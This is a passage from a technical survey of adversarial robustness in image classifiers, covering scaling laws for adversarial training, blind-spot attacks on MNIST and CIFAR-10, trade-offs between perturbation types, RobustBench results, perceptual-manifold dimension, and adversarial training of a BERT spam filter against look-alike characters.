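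The first case corresponds to the best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. It processed 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different generated images and some real CIFAR-10 photographs. Its robust accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy was 93.68%. Going from the first case to the second would take a hundred times as much computation and add about 4 points.

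The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. With good images, the two should grow at roughly the same rate, so with a hundred times the computation, each should be about ten times as large. By the formula, the 2023 record holder was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with less than a third as many parameters on more images, using the same total computation. It reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

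The best run took about 450 times as much computation as ordinary training of the same network for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. It processed 500 million images instead of 10 million, and the ten-step attack and the TRADES loss made the computation for each image about nine times as large.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that their adversarial training runs took about 7822 × N × D arithmetic operations, about 1,300 times the usual estimate of 6 × N × D for language models. This ratio overstates how much computation adversarial training adds, because the attack and the TRADES loss account for only a factor of 9. The remaining factor of about 145 comes from the repeated use of weights. A language model uses each weight about once for every token (a word or part of a word), and D counts tokens. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so it uses the same weight at many positions,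 and D counts whole images.

### Forecasts and their weak point

Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with perfect training images. They estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. That is about 700 million times the computation of their best run, and would take 25,000 high-end graphics processors about 3,000 years. They conclude that larger runs alone will not solve the problem and that better algorithms and network designs are needed.

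The formula is reliable within the range of the experiments. It predicted the loss on two sets of generated images that were not used in the fit. It also predicted the best network's accuracy to within about a percentage point, although training that network took about six times as much computation as the largest run used in the fit. Curves like these can show which resource is limiting and what effect increasing it several times over is likely to have.

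The forecast of 10³⁰ operations is about four billion times the size of the largest fitted run, and the curve is almost flat there, so a small error in the floor causes an enormous error in the predicted computation. By the formula above, raising the target from 87% to 89% multiplies the computation tens of thousands of times, and the uncertainty in the floor is equivalent to about those two percentage points. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a formula of a different shape, which gave a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48. Converted in the same way, this puts the plateau at about 87%, so no amount of computation would reach 90%. The prediction for perfect images is also an extrapolation, because the experiments included no images with an FID below 1.65.

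A fitted curve also describes only the setup that produced it, and all these runs used one family of networks, one data set and one training method. A better method would change the constants, as the newer diffusion model did in 2023. The plateau near 90% is a reasonable estimate of the limit for this setup, but it is not a limit on adversarial training in general. The figure of 10³⁰ is best read as "far out of reach with this setup".

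The same proportions may not hold for other attacks. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models that had been trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, most of them without adversarial training. The attacks made visible changes, such as laying geometric patterns over the picture, and used no information about the network. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with an attack success rate about 3 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a rate about 13 points lower. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so these figures do not fully separate the two effects. Some models trained on carefully selected images were more robust than others trained on far more images. The study did not test the CIFAR-10 formula, but its results are a reason to doubt that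 more data alone would produce robustness without adversarial training.

### Attacked images that people misread

A plateau below 100% could reflect a limit of the method or of the test. The min-max objective assumes that no permitted change alters what an image shows. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified and gave them to three members of their team and to GPT-4, a language model that can also read images. Each chose one of the ten classes for every image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later also classified the unaltered versions.

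The participants' accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and each person's fell by at least 21%. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four participants classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images no longer showed their labelled class clearly. In some of these, the object had become unrecognisable. In 39% of them, most of the participants gave the same wrong answer as the network, since an attacked horse, for example, could look like a dog.

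Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, since the 7,371 correct answers are now out of 9,273 images instead of 10,000. This correction can only raise the score, because nobody examined the images that the network classified correctly. Some of those may also be unclear, and removing them would lower the score.

The 90.46% estimate of human performance also assumes that people would classify all of those 7,371 images correctly. It does not measure how people would fare under an attack designed for them, since the changes were chosen to fool the network. The sample was only three colleagues who already knew the data set, a limitation that Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. The close match between the estimate and the predicted plateau is therefore suggestive at most.

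The basic finding is more certain than the exact count. A budget of 8/255 can change what some of these tiny photographs appear to show, so a network could get a perfect score on this benchmark only by giving some answers that people would call wrong. The same thing can happen during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an attack of the kind used in training that turns a horse into something between a horse and a dog, while the label remains "horse". But unclear images explain only 727 of the 2,629 failures. A person could still classify the other 1,902 images correctly.

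### Current scores and the loss of clean accuracy

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. These were its leading results as of July 2026, when Bunzel compared its entries with ordinary classifiers. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy compared with ordinary networks of identical architecture.

| Data set and budget | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that network | Best ordinary clean accuracy | Average loss, same architecture |
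|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

All four leading networks use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training. The newest entries date from 2024, so the list may lack more recent work. The best CIFAR-10 network has the same design as the one Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million samples, and is 1.6 points more robust. On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 listed networks used no additional training data, so most of the progress must have come from other sources, such as better network designs and training recipes.

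The loss of clean accuracy affects every user, even if nobody attacks the system. The best robust CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, about thirteen times the 0.5% that the best ordinary network misclassifies. Part of this difference comes from architecture. Comparing networks of the same architecture removes that part, but the average for CIFAR-100 is based on only ten networks and the average for ℓ2 attacks on only nine.

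More training data has reduced the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues found that additional images raised the clean accuracy of ordinary training by only 0.4 points, to 96.4%, but raised that of adversarial training by 4.8 points, to 89.7%. The gap in clean accuracy narrowed from about 11 points to about 7, although Chen and colleagues had proved that more data can widen the gap in clean loss for a simple linear classifier. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the clean accuracy of adversarial training also rose, from 84.55% without generated images to 91.24% with 50 million.

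Combining two networks can further reduce the loss of clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of a robust and an ordinary classifier, has the highest clean accuracy among the entries for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, 4.3 points below the best ordinary result. However, both networks have to run on every image.

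## Attacks on inputs and changes that training left out

Researchers usually measure robust accuracy on test images that closely resemble the training images, altered by the same kind and size of change as in training. Neither condition is guaranteed in practice. A scanner may produce greyer images than the training set contains, and an attacker may make a few large changes instead of many small ones. In experiments that drop one of these conditions, some networks lose nearly all of their robustness while remaining just as accurate on unaltered inputs.

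### Distance from the training images

The min-max objective covers only a small box of inputs around each training image, so protection should weaken with distance from those images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, using the public MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues. Pixel-by-pixel comparison measures distance poorly, because shifting a photograph slightly to one side changes thousands of values but not its subject. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore compared features, the numbers that a late layer of a network computes from an image. They measured how far each test image was from the training data by averaging its distances to the five training images with the most similar features.

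They then grouped the correctly classified test images by distance and attacked them with a method that usually finds smaller changes than PGD. Attacks tended to succeed more often as the distance grew. The same trend appeared on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and on photographs of German traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, it also held when they averaged the distance over 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours instead of five.

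Distance is therefore a useful predictor, but the correlation does not prove that missing training data cause the failures. An image far from its neighbours may simply be hard to classify, such as a cat seen from an odd angle, so the network gets it right by only a narrow margin. It could be easy to attack even with many more training examples.

Zhang and colleagues also compared whole data sets. The divergence in this table measures how much the feature distributions of the training and test images differ, and is zero if the two distributions are the same.

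| Data set | Budget | Divergence | Average distance (normalised) | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.42 | 86.1% | 6.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.40 | 98.2% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.571 | 0.67 | 87.0% | 37.9% |

Attack success rises with divergence, but three data sets with three different budgets are weak evidence. Fashion-MNIST would probably not come first with the MNIST budget of 0.3, and by average distance it is slightly worse than MNIST. The attack success figure for CIFAR-10 is also too low. It corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 54%, but AutoAttack later reduced the network of Mądry and colleagues to 44%, succeeding on about half of the images the network had classified correctly.

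### The blind-spot test

An experiment that moves the inputs away from the training data gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Zhang and colleagues looked for blind spots, which are regions of valid inputs far from the training data where the network is accurate but easily attacked. They altered every pixel value of a test image by the formula

x′ = αx + β

where x runs from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white, α sets the contrast and β adds brightness. With α = 0.7 and β = 0, black becomes a dark grey (0.15 on the usual scale from 0 to 1) and white becomes a light grey (0.85). The digits remain easy to read. The MNIST network classified 98.4% of them correctly, compared with 98.2% of the originals.

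They then attacked the dimmed images. With the usual budget of 0.3, the success rate was 98.6%, compared with 9.7% on the original images. A change of 0.3 is relatively larger in a picture with less contrast, so they repeated the attack with the budget reduced in proportion, to 0.21, and it still succeeded on 82.5% of images. On Fashion-MNIST, reducing contrast to 90% and slightly brightening the images raised the success rate from 6.4% to 62.6%, or to 56.0% with a reduced budget, while clean accuracy stayed at about 86%.

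The distances of the dimmed images to the training set had nearly the same distribution as those of the originals, so a monitoring program that rejected unusually distant inputs would have let nearly all of the dimmed images through. This also weakens the explanation by distance, since the images lost their protection without moving far by the measure that had predicted success before.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) give a more specific explanation in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They trained an MNIST network of the same design against ℓ∞ attacks and found that its first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold close to the attack budget. Most of an MNIST image is pure black, and an attacker who can add at most 0.3 to a black pixel cannot exceed a threshold of 0.3. If the background is already grey, the same attack can push pixels above the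 threshold.

Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation closely. The table orders some of them by the highest value the attack can give a background pixel.

| Contrast | Added brightness | Background before attack | Budget | Highest background value | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 90% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
| 80% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
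| 90% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.20% |
| 70% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.50% |
| 70% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 98.60% |
| 70% | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

All 13 of their MNIST results fall in this order. In the sixth row, the white strokes of the digit stay fully white and the budget is smaller than in training, so only the background is more exposed than in the original images. The success rate is still 82.5%.

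Much of the collapse on MNIST therefore probably comes from a thresholding shortcut that works only on black backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues are right that the network's robustness did not carry over to inputs that the training set lacked. But the MNIST result does not show how large the collapse would be on photographs, which offer no such threshold, and they ran the dimming test only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they estimate that about half of the test images already lie in blind spots. They made that estimate by counting images that are easy to attack, so it cannot be evidence that blind spots make those images easy to attack.

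### Training with certificates

Some training methods replace the attack with a mathematical certificate, which is a proven upper limit on the loss inside each box of allowed changes around an image. They train the network to reduce that limit. This removes the risk that a weak attack misses a harmful change, but these methods still calculate the limit only for the training images.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the blind-spot test on networks trained with two such methods, both published in 2018. Against the first, by Wong and Kolter, attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 succeeded on 2.15% of the original MNIST test images. Reducing the contrast to 90% and adding 0.05 of brightness raised the success rate to 86.35%, or 80.7% with the smaller budget, but lowered clean accuracy only from 97.5% to 97.4%. Against the second, by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, which uses ℓ2 changes, the success rate rose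 from 12.2% to 58.9%.

These attacks do not refute any certificate, because a certificate covers only one image and the box around it. A user can therefore still calculate a certificate for each new input and treat the network's answer with caution when the calculation fails. However, the experiment shows that training for certificates on one set of images does not ensure that similar images will have them.

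### Whether a dimmed digit is a fair test

One objection is that the network was not trained to resist such an attack. Dimming raises a black pixel to 0.15, and the smaller attack can raise it by another 0.21, for a total change of 0.36, which exceeds the training budget of 0.3. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test lies outside the usual threat model.

The objection is right if the attacker has to start from an image in the MNIST test set, but weaker if the dimmed digit can itself be the starting image. For example, a bank's scanner might produce images of digits on grey paper, and the attacker's budget would then be measured from the grey image. Whether the network should resist the attack depends on whether its task includes grey paper. Dimming doesn't disprove the robustness claimed for MNIST-like images, but anyone who wants to use the network on other digits needs to test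 it on those.

Data augmentation, adding altered copies of the training images, can remove a blind spot once someone has found it. Here an even simpler remedy is available if the contrast is known to be 70%: the program can restore the original contrast before classifying the image. This turns a change of 0.21 back into 0.3, which the network was trained to withstand. But if the program has to estimate the contrast from the image, an attacker may be able to distort the estimate.

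Removing every blind spot this way is much harder. Suppose that ten properties of a photograph, such as its brightness, sharpness and viewing angle, can vary independently, and that each needs five settings. One photograph then has 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, versions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no practical training set can cover all valid inputs in high dimensions. The count exaggerates the difficulty, since a network can learn to handle brightness and angle separately and then cope with combinations it has never seen. Researchers have to measure how much robustness carries over, and in one case, that of generated training images, it carried over well.

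Adversarial training may fall short even when it covers the right inputs. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) altered whole data sets without changing what the images showed, and trained and tested each network on the same altered version. Clean accuracy after ordinary training was stable across versions, but robust accuracy after adversarial training varied. Some versions of a task are therefore harder to learn robustly, even when training leaves out none of the alterations in the test images.

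Other evidence is more favourable. *Robust Local Features for Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2019) reports a training method that makes the loss less sensitive to changes in brightness than PGD training or TRADES does. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) cites findings that networks trained with PGD or TRADES keep their adversarial robustness on kinds of data they were not trained on. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compared 6,466 network designs on CIFAR-10 and found that designs with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on images degraded by noise, blur and similar faults. This did not hold for changes in contrast, the property that Zhang and colleagues altered. The degraded images had not been attacked, so the correlation concerns only ordinary accuracy on them.

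### Why robustness to one kind of change can exclude another

A network can also fail on an ordinary image if the attacker changes it in a way that training left out. A third common limit, the ℓ1 bound, restricts the total size of all the changes. An ℓ1 bound of 12 lets an attacker turn 12 values from black to full brightness, which an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 does not allow. Rotating an image or moving it sideways is another kind of change.

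Tramèr and Boneh prove that in some tasks, a classifier cannot resist two kinds of change at once. In their model, one strong feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with a fixed probability. Each of d weak features has a mean of η times the label, where η is small, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. One classifier could use only the strong feature, and another could add up all the weak ones.

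| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Every feature can change by 0.06 (ℓ∞) | Changes can total 2 (ℓ1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sum of weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

In an example from the +1 class, the weak features add up to about 300, give or take 100. The ℓ∞ attack lowers each by 0.06, which lowers the sum by 600, to about −300. The ℓ1 attack can lower the sum by only 2, but it can instead use its whole budget to change the strong feature from +1 to −1.

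A more sophisticated classifier would not help. Suppose one attack lowers all the weak features of a +1 example by 0.06, so that they are centred on −0.03, as in the other class, while the strong feature is unchanged. A second attack reverses only the strong feature of a −1 example. The two altered examples have exactly the same distribution, but their correct labels are +1 and −1. Any classifier must therefore have an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, which is no better than giving the same answer every time.

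Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts, where the attacker hides the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones. They caution that these distributions are much simpler than real data. A photograph usually contains many clues to its subject, and some may remain reliable under both kinds of attack. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how severe the conflict is for photographs.

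### Training on several kinds of change

The simplest way to train against several kinds of change is to run a separate attack for each. The network can then train on all the resulting images, which Tramèr and Boneh call the "avg" strategy, or only on the one with the highest loss, which they call "max". The computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. With three ten-step attacks, the "max" strategy needs about 31 passes per image, compared with 11 for a single attack.

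One experiment on CIFAR-10 tested two kinds of change: ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, and rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to 3 pixels. A network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks had 71.0% robust accuracy against those attacks, but only 8.7% when the attacker could choose either kind of change for each image. Training on both kinds raised the latter figure to 65.7%. The conflict was much milder than in the theory, since this was only about 5 points below the first network's accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks alone.

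An attacker who can choose either kind of change may also be able to mix them. When Tramèr and Boneh gave the attacker part of each budget, so that a slightly rotated image also received small pixel changes, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, a mixed attack of this kind reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10 had a smaller effect, reducing accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

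Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined the attacks more closely. At every step, their method computes the gradient once, tries an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 step, and keeps whichever raises the loss most, so the attack can switch between kinds of change. They compared it with the simpler strategies on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The last column counts an image only if the network withstands all three kinds of attack.

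| Attacks in training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| All, "max" | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All, "avg" | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| All, combined at every step | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The combined method lowered accuracy by 2.7 points against ℓ∞ attacks and by 2.2 points on clean images, but it tripled the share of images classified correctly under every attack. This is good evidence that much of the apparent conflict on CIFAR-10 came from poor training methods. The combined method does need more computation. By Bartoldson and colleagues' measure, an ordinary attack step takes as much computation as 2 forward passes. A combined step takes about 5, for one gradient and three trial evaluations, only slightly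 less than the 6 needed for three separate steps.

Training against more than one kind of attack may also take more data. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments on CIFAR-10, networks trained on two kinds of attack reached 100% accuracy on the training images under attack but were far less accurate on test images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they could not learn features that resist both attacks.

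*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) avoids training one network on conflicting goals by training up to three copies side by side, one on clean images, one on ℓ∞ attacks and one on ℓ2 attacks. The method regularly averages the copies' weights, and each copy then resumes training from the average. The final network is no larger than an ordinary one, but producing it requires training all the copies.

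### What successful and failed attacks prove

A successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable on one image. Measuring how common such failures are requires attacking many images, and a single success does not show whether an attacker without access to the weights could have found the same change. If the change lies outside the threat model, the attack reveals a limit of the protection but does not contradict the reported robust accuracy.

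A failed attack proves much less, as the MNIST threshold shows. The network ignores a pixel whose value is below the threshold, so a small change to that pixel does not affect the loss, and its gradient is zero. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget allows a change large enough to cross the threshold, but PGD does not find it. Tramèr and Boneh found that their ℓ∞-trained network appeared robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks that use gradients, but failed against attacks that use only the network's predictions.

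Training can favor this false robustness. Under gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the ℓ∞-trained network had a lower training loss than the networks trained directly on those attacks, even though it was far less robust. When Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on all three kinds of attack, it also learned the threshold, and gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to about 50%. Single-step attacks fail to reveal a similar weakness in catastrophic overfitting, but here multi-step PGD failed to reveal it too.

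Maini and colleagues repeatedly had this problem while tuning their MNIST networks. Nearly all of the networks they trained had more than 50% accuracy against gradient attacks. After they added one attack that does not use gradients, only 10% of the settings they tried for the "max" strategy gave more than 40% accuracy. Their combined method had more than 50% accuracy in about 40% of its runs, and its best network reached 58.4% against all the attacks.

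Croce and colleagues therefore use AutoAttack for RobustBench but also accept results from attacks that other researchers design for a specific defence, especially where AutoAttack's output suggests that its estimate of robustness is too high.

### Smaller and larger budgets

An attacker may make the same kind of change used in training but in a different amount. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a separate CIFAR-10 network for each of five perturbation budgets and attacked every network at all five budgets with twenty-step PGD.

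| Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

Hou and Liu conclude that robustness learned at one budget transfers poorly to others, but this is true mainly when the attack exceeds the training budget. The network trained at 1/255 kept only 20.5% accuracy at 8/255, less than half that of the network trained at 8/255. Against smaller attacks, the network trained at 8/255 was within 4 points of the best result at 2/255 and slightly ahead of all the others at 4/255. Its main disadvantage was an 11-point loss of clean accuracy. Someone who does not know how strong the attacks will be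 can therefore train for the largest plausible budget and lose accuracy mostly on clean inputs.

Drawing a random budget for each training step is a compromise that gave 87.59% accuracy on clean images and 39.21% against attacks with a budget of 8/255. Hou and Liu's method does better by giving the network the expected budget as a second input, which adjusts its internal calculations. On CIFAR-10, one such network had 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% accuracy at 8/255, with only 4.6% more parameters.

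Results like these depend on choosing the right setting before an attack, when its budget is unknown. Hou and Liu report that their network also handles attacks that do not match the setting. The method was less successful on harder data. With a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, it had 21.82% accuracy at 8/255, while a network trained only for that budget had 39.61%.

### Starting from a pre-trained network

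The networks in these experiments learned from a single data set. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests whether prior training on a large collection of images makes robustness carry over better. It adversarially trains 40 pre-trained networks on six small data sets, in 1,440 combinations of network, data set, loss and training procedure. All the training attacks were ℓ∞ with a budget of 4/255. The tests used clean images and ℓ∞ attacks, as well as three categories that were new to the networks: ℓ2 attacks, ℓ1 attacks, and 11 common faults such as blur, noise and snow.

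The best overall choice was a convolutional network pretrained on labelled images from a very large version of ImageNet, with all its weights then adversarially trained using the TRADES loss. It averaged 66% accuracy across the six data sets and five categories. On two data sets, one of common objects and one of satellite images, the best networks exceeded 80% in every category.

Networks that did well in one category also tended to do well in the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8. This is compatible with the conflict between kinds of change that Tramèr and Boneh found, because they varied the training attack on a fixed network design, while the 2025 study compared different networks under the same attack. A network with better features can improve in every category at once, so choosing a good network to start from is one way to gain protection against unforeseen changes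 without attacking each image in more ways.

Networks with adversarial pre-training on ImageNet did best when the additional training was short or limited to the last layer. When the whole network was trained for 50 epochs, the best of them ranked only ninth. The extra computation for adversarial pre-training therefore helped mainly users who could do little training of their own.

### Spam filters and look-alike characters

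Attackers need different methods for text filters, because a letter can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) adapted the language model BERT to recognise spam in text messages and tested it against nine kinds of change. Six are visible, such as a misspelling or an extra space inside a word. The other three are hard or impossible to see: inserting invisible characters, replacing letters with look-alikes from another alphabet, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a", and using control characters to reverse the order in which text appears.

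They then trained one version of the filter on examples of all nine changes and another on examples of only two of them (inserted letters and invisible characters). The table shows the share of altered spam that each version detected.

| Change | No adversarial training | Trained on two kinds | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra space | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Reversed order | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
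| Look-alike characters | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

The second filter was at most 2.3 points behind the first on the five visible changes it had not trained on, but 19.8 points behind on look-alike characters. Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over within a class of changes but much less well between classes. They attribute the gap to the fact that look-alikes replace a letter's underlying code, while the visible changes rearrange or replace ordinary characters.

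The evidence for transfer within a class is weaker than the small gaps make it seem. BERT already detected at least 94% of the visibly altered messages without any adversarial training, which left little room for improvement. For extra spaces, training on two kinds of change produced half the improvement that training on all nine did. For look-alike characters, it produced about two-thirds, and the detection rate nearly doubled even though this training included no such characters. A fifth of the altered messages still got through, which is enough for a spammer who can send the same text to thousands of people.

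The scores after adversarial training may also be too high, because Salman and colleagues tested the retrained filters on altered messages they had made earlier. A new search for changes that fool the retrained filters could do more damage. On the other hand, their changes are realistic. When they sent altered messages between real phones, look-alikes and invisible characters arrived intact, though reversed text did not.

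Combining the partly trained filter with two filters of different designs, and treating a message as spam if any of the three flagged it, raised detection of look-alikes from 79.7% to 88.6%. But it also flagged 2.94% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.82% for the single filter trained on all nine changes. If one message in twenty is spam, about 36% of the messages the combination flags would be legitimate, compared with 14% for the single filter.

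## Measurements of the whole input space

Dimmed digits and rotated photographs are still recognisable pictures, but recognisable pictures make up almost none of the possible images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube. Nearly every point in that cube looks like television static. A network still assigns a class to every point, and several research groups have tried to measure how it divides up the cube.

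### How much of the space training covers

With a budget of 8/255, adversarial training covers a box around each training image that is at most 16/255 as wide as the cube in every dimension. Each box therefore fills at most (16/255)^3072 of the cube, or about 10^−3694, and all 50,000 boxes together fill at most about 10^−3689.

This tiny fraction proves little by itself, because almost all of the remaining space is noise that no camera would produce. Suppose there were 10^100 different photographs and training covered the box around every one of them. The boxes would still fill at most 10^−3594 of the cube. A network can also generalise beyond its boxes. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, ten training examples were enough to make a linear classifier robust on nearly all new inputs. Researchers have to examine how trained networks behave outside the boxes to find out how far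 the protection extends.

### Perceptual manifolds

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, published in March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. The manifold for "cat" includes clear photographs of cats, but also any noise that the network confidently classifies as a cat. They sampled each manifold with a search much like a PGD attack, but with a chosen target class and no perturbation budget. The search starts from an image whose values are chosen at random between 0 and 1, and stops once the probability of the target class exceeds 0.9. They repeated it to collect up to a million images per class, and then estimated the dimension of the collection.

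Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions. A network's output changes continuously, so a small enough change in any direction leaves the probability above 0.9. A useful measure therefore has to give little weight to directions in which the images hardly vary. The participation ratio does this:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance of the images along one of D perpendicular directions. With three directions and variances of 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 2. The ratio would be 3 if the three variances were equal, and 1 if all the variance lay along one direction.

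As a check, Salvatore and his co-authors used a second estimate based on how far each image is from its two nearest neighbours. In a space with many dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is hardly farther away than the nearest. The median ratio of the two distances is 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so it gives only lower bounds for perceptual manifolds.

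### Dimension and robust accuracy

The undefended network in this table had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Set of images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Perceptual manifold, undefended network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Perceptual manifold, most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

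Across 18 networks from RobustBench, higher robust accuracy was associated with lower dimension by both measures, although none of the networks was trained to reduce dimension. This counts in favour of adversarial training, which constrains a network only inside tiny boxes around photographs but also changes how it responds to noise far outside them.

Salvatore and colleagues call the large remaining gap exponential misalignment. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so they infer that networks confidently recognise a class in exponentially many images where people would not. They predict that no network will be fully robust until the dimension of its perceptual manifolds falls to that of human concepts.

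The images they found give some support to this prediction. Most looked like noise, even for fairly robust networks. But on a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the search turned noise into recognisable horses, dogs and deer. These classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, the lowest for that network. On another network, with 60.04% robust accuracy, recognisable dogs and horses appeared at participation ratios of about 300.

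But a network can become much more robust without a large fall in dimension. A network that Wong and colleagues trained with their fast method had 43.21% robust accuracy and participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, which is 98% of the maximum.

A low dimension also does not guarantee that a network's images vary in the same ways as photographs. Photographs consist mostly of broad areas of light and dark, with much less fine detail. Samples from undefended networks had about as much fine variation as coarse, like white noise. Samples from robust networks were closer to photographs in this respect, but their main directions of variation matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

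The results on ImageNet were similar. Photographs of one class had a participation ratio of about 20, while an undefended ResNet-50 had more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. The dimension again fell as robust accuracy rose. The comparison included only networks with at least 70% clean accuracy, which makes it less likely that the trend came from robust networks being worse classifiers. Textures and parts of objects began to appear in the samples from the most robust networks.

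### From dimension to vulnerability

Salvatore and colleagues propose that high dimension causes adversarial examples. If the "cat" manifold extends in nearly every direction, it should pass close to every image, so a small change will take a photograph of a dog into it. They made this precise in a toy model where the manifold is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space with D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

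(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Along each of them, the point and the ellipsoid differ by two random numbers between 0 and 1, whose average squared difference is 1/6. The second term is the distance still to cover in the other directions if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the point. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

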